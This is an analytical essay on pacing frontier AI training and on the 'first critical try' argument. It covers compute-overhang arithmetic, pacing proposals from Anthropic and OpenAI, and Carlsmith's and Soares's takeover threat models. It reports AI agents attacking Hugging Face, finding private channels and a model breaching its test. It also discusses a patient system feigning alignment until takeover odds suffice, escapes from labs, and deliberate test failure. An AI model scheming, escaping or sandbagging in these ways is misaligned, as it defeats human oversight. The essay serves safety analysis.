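If the computing power available for the largest training run grows fivefold a year, then after a two-year pause that stops training but not the construction of data centres, developers could train with 25 times as much computing power as before. If chips keep improving at Belrose's rate but nobody buys more of them, they could train with only about 1.7 times as much.

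A 25-fold increase in computing power would add about 21 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues took from Epoch AI's data. That is a year and a half of progress at the recent trend. A developer could divide this increase into three steps, each multiplying computing power by about 2.9, and test each model before training the next. Each step would add about 7 points, or six months of progress.

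Belrose's answer was that ending a pause in stages can't fully solve the problem, because the computing power that developers may legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. The arithmetic supports this for any developer that wants to catch up completely. While it works through the backlog, the supply of chips keeps growing, so to catch up in T years it needs:

number of threefold steps = ln(25 × 5^T) / ln 3

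| Time taken to catch up | Threefold steps | Time between steps |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.4 | 2.7 months |
| Two years | 5.9 | 4.1 months |
| Four years | 8.8 | 5.5 months |
| Never | — | 8.2 months |

The last row shows the normal pace, at which fivefold annual growth produces a threefold step every 8.2 months. A developer with a 12-week correction cycle, as in the earlier example of accelerated research, could not quite keep pace with the steps if it tried to catch up within a year, but it could if it took two. It could also choose not to catch up and let growth resume from the lower level at the old rate. AI Impacts thinks something like this usually happens.

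An overhang therefore makes a large step possible but not necessary. Developers, or the governments that regulate them, decide how large the steps are, but a decision to take small steps is hard to keep to when others can move faster. Suppose two companies come out of a pause with the same 25-fold backlog. One goes straight to the full amount. The other takes three steps, with four months of testing after each of the first two, so it starts its largest training run eight months later. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A company that took eight months longer could lose its lead over every American rival and perhaps over the Chinese ones as well.

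### Pacing in 2026

The pauses that followed the incidents of 2026 lasted days or weeks. At fivefold yearly growth, computing power increases by about 2% in five days and about 20% in six weeks, so pauses this short create almost no overhang. They do put the companies that pause at a competitive disadvantage. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards that would let companies be cautious without falling behind.

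Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the whole field deliberately. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". He gave two reasons for his change of mind, AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face, and he proposed three measures:

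- Companies would give independent evaluators access like an employee's, so that outsiders could verify what was happening during training. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

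Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Like Altman in 2023, he holds that time is most valuable once systems are powerful enough to learn from. In September, Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself.

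Pacing the growth of training compute would leave a smaller backlog of unused computing power than a pause. If companies trained no new models for two years but kept building data centres, they would have 25 times the computing power used to train their latest models. If they increased training compute 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the gap would be only fourfold, and they would have new models to learn from throughout. They could avoid the fourfold gap too by building data centres more slowly.

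If companies slowed releases without slowing research, the public would face larger jumps in capability than the developers would, as with Anthropic's unreleased models. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

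### Limits on each step and on the time between them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds better AI and rules for pacing progress in general. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Under his plan, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop its successor, and regulators could block training as well as release.

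Anthropic has adopted milder versions on its own. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company will try a 14-day wait. It has also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, postponed the general release of some advanced models, and said it would delay training further if its safety work had not progressed enough. Mathur adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and that no incident prompted the delay.

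A 14-day wait is shorter than the three-week minimum for a correction cycle in the earlier example. A 90-day wait would be long enough for the full 12-week cycle, and it would limit a company to about four rounds a year in which one model helps build the next. But a waiting period controls only the time between steps. A company could wait 90 days and then take an enormous step, so the rule also needs to limit the size of each step.

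OpenAI has proposed such a limit. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability until they can monitor AI much better, and then set another limit further on. He would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, a further fall of 0.06 to 0.08, which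 is about the same as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The measure has serious gaps. Pachocki acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed much of the progress since 2024. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms of the token probabilities add up to −91 for each. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.91 and one that splits it into 130 scores 0.70, so the two seem hugely different in capability. Developers could solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they also test on different data, so they would still need a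 shared text that none of them had trained on.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded the proposal on 30 November. According to A News, they want developers to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

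### Objections to the pacing plans

In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI calls Amodei's waiting periods too short and says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The waiting periods alone would not stop it, since four to six rounds a year could still bring very fast progress if each round were large. Whether the whole plan would stop it depends on how strict its safety thresholds turn out to be.

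Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that thresholds can work. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict what dangers a model might pose, so approving individual models could give companies an official justification for continuing. If they are right, dividing progress into stages would add little safety, because developers would pass each test without learning whether the next step was safe.

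Others distrust the people making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's second essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and left the government little power to block dangerous models. Amodei had promised in the essay to make legislation based on his principles a top priority, but Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong safety laws.

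Competition with China limits any American agreement to slow AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. Chip controls could lengthen the American lead and allow more time for testing. But if Chinese models are six to 12 months behind, Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the American lead, unless the controls work very well or China slows down too.

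Unused computing power also makes an agreement to hold back training harder to keep the longer it lasts. If the members' data centres keep growing, a company could scale up its training further by leaving later. At fivefold yearly growth, a company that had frozen its training could use more than twice as much computing power for it by leaving after six months, and 25 times as much by leaving after two years. Evaluators inside the companies might detect a large training run early, but somebody would then need the authority to stop it.

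Congress could provide that authority. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders have called for AI legislation, though the White House may resist. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, also expects a clash with President Trump, who opposes broad restrictions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that goes further than either company. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. A pause without a fixed end date would give companies less reason to stockpile chips, but the rules that ended it would have to specify how quickly developers could use the computing power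 they had.

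## The first failure that could not be corrected

Suppose every developer kept to a strict pacing agreement, making each generation of AI only slightly stronger than the last and correcting its known faults before training the next. Capability would still rise, and at some point AI systems might be able to disempower humanity if they tried. The first critical try is the first occasion on which people could not survive an alignment failure, and so could not learn from it.

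Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, made this problem central to his case for pessimism in 2022, in a passage the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, but argues that once a system is powerful enough, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". His examples of a system this dangerous include one that could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked. He thinks that with unlimited retries, humanity would work out within a hundred years which ideas were any good.

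The argument has three premises:

1. At some point, one or more AI systems will be able to disempower humanity if they try.
2. If they try and succeed, nobody will be able to correct them, so the failure will teach nothing.
3. The way systems behave before that point may not show how they will behave after it.

If all three premises are true, people have to know in advance that the systems won't use their power, and have to learn this from situations in which the systems didn't have that power. The second premise is close to a definition, so the dispute is mostly about the first and third. None of the premises is about how fast capability rises or how large the steps are.

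Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the argument to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

### The mock dictator

Soares illustrates the third premise in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Suppose a country is considering making Bob its dictator. To find out whether he would abuse the position, it first makes him mock dictator of a town and watches him. Soares thinks this test is unreliable even if Bob behaves well, because the townspeople could still beat him up or deny him the job, so abusing his power there would be foolish whatever he wanted. As a real dictator he could order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election,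 and nobody has seen how he responds to having that option.

Promoting Bob more gradually would help less than one might expect. The country could give him a larger town, then a county, then a province, but as long as the national government can remove him, each post tests only how he behaves under supervision. The crucial step is giving him control of the army, because the government can then no longer remove him. His abilities need not change when that happens.

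An AI could follow the same pattern without planning to. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against a critical review, Harms points out that systems too weak to take over might never think about doing so, because thinking about it would not get them anything they want. The first system able to succeed might then be the first to put much effort into scheming. That system might also closely resemble its predecessors, and Harms considers this hard to judge.

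Developers have some advantages over Bob's country. They can run the same model thousands of times, read its written reasoning and build simulations in which it seems to have real power. Soares replies that they would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether a simulation puts it in the same state as the real situation would. Anthropic had a mild version of this problem when it re-ran Claude Mythos 5's breach and the model stopped only once it had unambiguous evidence that its target was real. The model behaved better when it was certain, but its behaviour under uncertainty was still a poor guide to what it would do once it was sure.

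### How a smooth curve can hide a threshold

A small gain in skill can greatly change a system's options. If a model must defeat five safeguards to escape and can defeat only four, a slight improvement that lets it defeat the fifth also lets it escape.

An AI system's options can also grow without a new model. A developer may give an existing system access to more tools, or firms and armies may come to depend on it. Deployment can therefore bring people closer to the threshold while they learn about the systems they already have.

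Carlsmith notes that a sharp threshold is a simplification. Any attempt to take over would have some chance of success, and each system in a series might have a slightly better chance than the one before. People might then see several failed attempts before one that was likely to succeed, but this depends on how good a system's chances must be before it considers an attempt worthwhile.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system wants power and judges its chances correctly. Compared with doing nothing, it would gain G from a successful takeover and lose L from a failed one. An attempt is worthwhile for it once its chance of success, p, reaches:

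p ≥ L / (G + L)

If the system would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure, it acts once its chance of success reaches 10%. If it would lose nine times as much from failure as it would gain from success, it waits until that chance reaches 90%. The table compares developers whose systems' chance of success rises by 5 percentage points per generation with developers whose systems' chance rises by 45 points.

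| The system acts when its chance of success reaches | Chance that people stop the first attempt, with steps of 5 points | With steps of 45 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

Small increases in capability help against a rash system, because its first attempt comes early and will probably fail, but they do not help against a patient one. A patient system behaves well through successive generations until it is likely to win, so its behaviour changes suddenly even though its chance of success has risen smoothly.

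Nobody knows which row future systems would belong in, if they wanted power at all. A system that overestimated its chances would act too early, which would be better for everyone else. A system that expected its developer to replace it soon might also act too early, because it would have less to lose. A system that was content for its successor to take over could wait.

### What makes a try critical

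Carlsmith thinks the phrase "first critical try" can make an ordinary feature of life sound peculiar to AI. Any action is a critical try for the assumptions it depends on. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting their life that nobody has poisoned it, and would have no chance to learn from being wrong. Nobody worries about this, because the assumption is almost certainly true. Similarly, a small experiment near a supervolcano could in theory set off an eruption that killed everyone, but if that is extremely unlikely, the lack of a second chance is no reason to cancel the experiment.

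Having no second chance therefore makes failure worse, but not more likely. To show that AI is especially dangerous, one also has to show that failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith thinks it may well be, but regards that as a separate question.

He also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing succeeded because engineers could learn enough beforehand in similar but less dangerous settings. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that developers can't do the same. That is a stronger claim than saying they get only one attempt.

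A developer might survive even if it can't tell whether its new system is only pretending to be aligned so that it can seize power later. Training may not produce such systems by default, in which case the developer is safe without knowing how to prevent them. Carlsmith still considers it extremely frightening to go ahead when there is a substantial chance of being wrong.

He adds two complications. People may not know that they have reached the first critical try, so they can't count on taking special care when it comes. And if they get through it, they may go on to build a more powerful system that could also take over, which would be another critical try. From then on, increasing capability in smaller steps means going through more critical tries.

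### Four ways to be able to take over

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage because people could avoid some more easily than others.

| Kind of advantage | What it would take for people to lose control | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | People can avoid it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
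| Coordinated | Several agents that are able to coordinate try together | Harder, since people will probably need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlated | Several agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, since stopping them from coordinating is not enough |
| Long-term correlated | Several agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, since people have time to deal with each one |

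Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over the world. This would require keeping power widely distributed and continuing to improve defensive technology. The main threat is an agent that starts far ahead of everyone else, or quickly gets far ahead by copying or improving itself.

Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcome in the world. A developer that runs a thousand such copies has therefore not distributed power among a thousand agents. If each copy's goals concern only what happens to itself, he counts them separately. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify by this rule. One research model was responsible for most of it, but its copies might have been cooperating for a shared purpose or only because each was trying to improve its own score.

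Preventing any one AI from being able to take over alone (a unilateral advantage) may leave a group of AIs able to do so together (a coordinated advantage). People might need one superintelligent AI to defend computers against a superintelligent hacker, another to supervise an assistant whose behaviour they can't understand, and AI-run forces to resist an enemy's. Together, these AIs might hold most of the power. Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will probably reach this position eventually if AI development continues unabated.

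He suggests several ways to rely less on AI agents for protection. People could use AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, technology whose properties they can check, and forms of defence that are easier than attack. They could also deny agents the private channels they would need to plan together. The incidents of 2026 suggest that blocking such channels would take much more effort than developers were making, since OpenAI's agents found channels of their own though they were far from superintelligent.

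People could also lose control to AIs that never communicate with one another. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and a different AI later does the same elsewhere. If such escapes happen often enough and can't be contained, people could end up powerless even if the AIs are fighting one another.

Whether escapes overlap depends partly on how quickly people contain each one. Suppose that escapes happen at random, six times a year on average, and that people can cope with two uncontained escapes at once but not three. If m is the average number of uncontained escapes, the chance that there are three or more at any given moment is:

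1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

The chance is about 8% if containment takes two months (m = 1), but falls to 0.2% if it takes two weeks (m ≈ 0.23). Quick correction is therefore a good defence against failures spread over a long period.

The calculation assumes that the escapes are independent, but they might not be. A war or natural disaster could give many AIs a good opportunity to seek power at once. One AI's attempt could also prompt others to act, if they hoped to share in its success or feared that its failure would bring tighter controls on them. If five systems escape within a day, people who need two weeks to contain each one will still be overwhelmed. Christiano, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects an unrecoverable catastrophe during such a period of vulnerability, as one automated system's failure sets off others.

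A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that people could also lose control even if no AI or group of AIs could seize it. They might start something that they could stop but wouldn't, such as a tenfold acceleration of research whose combined effects nobody knows how to control. The reader argued that people could learn enough about such a process from smaller trials, but wouldn't without huge efforts. In that case, people's failure to act on what they could have learned would be the cause of disaster.

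### First try or last try

Some critics of the argument think "first try" is the wrong name. AI systems that can do many kinds of work already exist, and humanity has survived all their failures. By the time a system could disempower humanity, developers would have evidence from many generations of earlier systems, and AI would be helping them build the new one. On this view, that system would be the last try in a long series, and calling it the first makes people sound less prepared than they would be.

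The critics are right about the order of events, so developers would not face a dangerous system without relevant experience. But Bob's country also takes its final risk after many trials. The value of the earlier attempts depends on the third premise. A hundred generations of experience are excellent preparation if systems with little power reveal what they would do with a great deal of it, but that experience could mislead developers if a patient system would behave well in all hundred.

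Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have had much the same dispute. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier quoted the book's claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". She argued that this assumes, without saying so, that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn from studying them. She thinks people will get more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She complained that the book's conclusions depend on rapid takeoff, which the book barely mentions and never defends. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intellectual levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but Collier observed that it has spent plenty of time there.

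Harms replied with the example of an asteroid detected so late that people have only one chance to deflect it, even though they already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that present work on alignment is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. Harms agreed that gradual progress would give people useful practice on easier problems, but said it would give them no experience with systems strong enough to take over. He added that the AI in the book's own scenario can't improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity.

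In a comment on Harms's essay, Collier agreed that she had made the book's view of an intelligence explosion sound too extreme. But she maintained that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

Harms is right that continuous progress does not make a takeover reversible, so people get only one shot at the final problem, but Collier is also right that continuous progress could make that attempt much more likely to succeed. Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify the book's near certainty of extinction.

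In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill asked how anyone can be so confident that present work, if it is insufficient now, will stay insufficient. He suggested that researchers might have help from AI systems close to human level, and might also gain time by restricting misaligned systems or making deals with them. He gave 1–40% as an example of a risk of AI takeover that is high but not extremely high, and said he had elsewhere put the risk at 1–10%. He favours many partial measures, including ways of slowing an intelligence explosion.

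Another contributor reversed the question and asked why anyone should be confident that the work will be enough. This is a fair challenge to a developer that wants to go ahead, but it doesn't establish the book's conclusion. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends the book to general readers and calls its first two parts the best introduction to the risk for them, but finds its thesis unpersuasive because the book leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered.

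MacAskill's relative optimism depends partly on gradual progress. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. He gives a 10–20% chance to much larger explosions in progress, and says his more moderate expectation may explain much of why he is more optimistic than some others who study the risk. A larger explosion would leave people less time to use the help he describes.

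### Practising where failure is cheap

If people can't learn from failure at the threshold, they need another way to avoid it. They can study AI systems' motivations, limit what the systems can do, or do both. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes Carlsmith's own approach as controlling both motivations and options.

The most familiar substitute is rehearsal. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew to the Moon and tested the lander in lunar orbit, two months before Apollo 11 landed. The rehearsal was informative because the Moon was the same on both occasions. But an AI system that can tell it is in a rehearsal may behave differently than it would in deployment.

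Rehearsals depend heavily on gradual capability gains, because a test that gives an AI a realistic chance to escape tells developers more about its successor if the two have similar skills and training. But gradual gains don't make the options in a test any more like the real ones. Developers could narrow that gap by giving a system real but limited power, such as control over a budget the company could afford to lose. This would expose a system that abuses any power it gets, but not one that behaves well until it has more.

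### Relying on theory

A good enough theory could replace small steps, because it would predict how systems behave in untested conditions. Engineers routinely rely on theories this way. Soares worries that a theory can succeed everywhere people have checked it and still fail outside that range. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries, but anyone who used it to send a spacecraft to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

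This example favours small steps more than the mock dictator does. At a tenth of the speed of light, a spacecraft's momentum is 0.5% greater than Newton's formula predicts. At half the speed of light it is 15% greater, and at nine-tenths it is more than double. Engineers who increased the speed gradually and measured carefully would see the theory failing long before the error became large. Small steps will reveal the problem if theories of AI fail in this way, but there may be no growing error to measure if a system's behaviour changes only when it gains a real opportunity to take over.

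Soares thinks researchers are nowhere near having a theory of this kind. He also expects that a better understanding of how AI systems work would probably help people make them more capable before it helped make them safe, and that regulators would have trouble telling a sound theory from a convincing false one. He therefore recommends pursuing other routes to a good future. If people do use a powerful AI, he suggests keeping the task as undemanding as possible, so that an imperfect theory might be enough, as Newtonian mechanics is for putting a satellite into orbit. Like small steps in capability, this would reduce the distance between tested and untested conditions.

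A commenter on his essay drew the opposite lesson from the Wright brothers. The brothers started with published aerodynamics, found that much of it was wrong, and gathered their own data. According to the commenter, they quickly worked out how to steer once they had a good enough glider to practice with. This suggests that a usable theory of AI may come only from building capable systems. The comparison fails once an AI system could cause a failure that can't be corrected, because a glider crash endangers the pilot but leaves other people free to try again.

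AI systems might develop the theory faster than people could. A commenter on *I enjoyed most of IABED* summarised this hope as going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Researchers would still have to judge whether the theory was correct, and a plausible error would be most dangerous if nobody noticed it before the theory's first critical try.

### Keeping power spread out

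Another approach is to avoid ever facing a first critical try. If no AI or group of AIs could take over, people could survive an alignment failure and keep learning by trial and error.

Whether a developer gains a unilateral advantage depends more on its lead over other developers than on the size of each step in capability. Suppose three companies have equally strong systems and all make the same large jump in the same month. People could still use any two of the systems to restrain the third. If only one company makes the jump, nobody may have anything strong enough to restrain its system. Small steps limit how far one developer can get ahead before the others respond, although unreleased models weaken this protection.

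Distributing power is a less dependable safeguard against groups of AIs. It fails if the systems meant to restrain one another can coordinate, and systems built by similar methods may share the same flaw. Small capability gains could help people notice early attempts at coordination while the agents are still clumsy at it. OpenAI had such a warning in May 2026, but its agents still attacked Hugging Face in July.

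### Safety cases

A developer can also require itself, before going further, to argue that the next system will be safe. DeepMind's plan and OpenAI's November 2026 proposal both include such a requirement.

A safety case organises existing evidence, so it is only as good as the tests or theory behind it. Carlsmith expects many of the most relevant cases in the near term to rest heavily on claims about what a system can't do. He points out that a developer relying on such a claim to avoid disaster is making a critical try with respect to that claim. If the system is more capable than the tests indicated, the developer may not get a chance to revise the tests.

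If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 failures and 0.1% after 3,000. At 0.1%, a model that made a million attempts after deployment would succeed about a thousand times. If the model deliberately fails, or if the testers give it worse tools than its users will have, even 3,000 failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task.

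Safety cases based on inability go out of date with every gain in the relevant skill, so they depend on small capability gains or a wide safety margin. Cases based on containment last longer if the safeguards could contain a much more capable system. A case showing that a system has no wish to take over could in principle remain valid after a large capability gain, but it would need a reliable theory of the system's motives or tests that the system could not recognise as tests.

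The timing of the case also matters. A developer that makes its case before release can draw on tests of the finished model, but one that makes it before training has to predict what the model will be able to do. Input continuity makes such predictions easier, and small steps limit how wrong they can be. A developer could also divide training into stages, testing the unfinished model after each one and making a new case before the next. It would then be learning by trial and error inside the company, and its safeguards would have to hold throughout training as well as after release.
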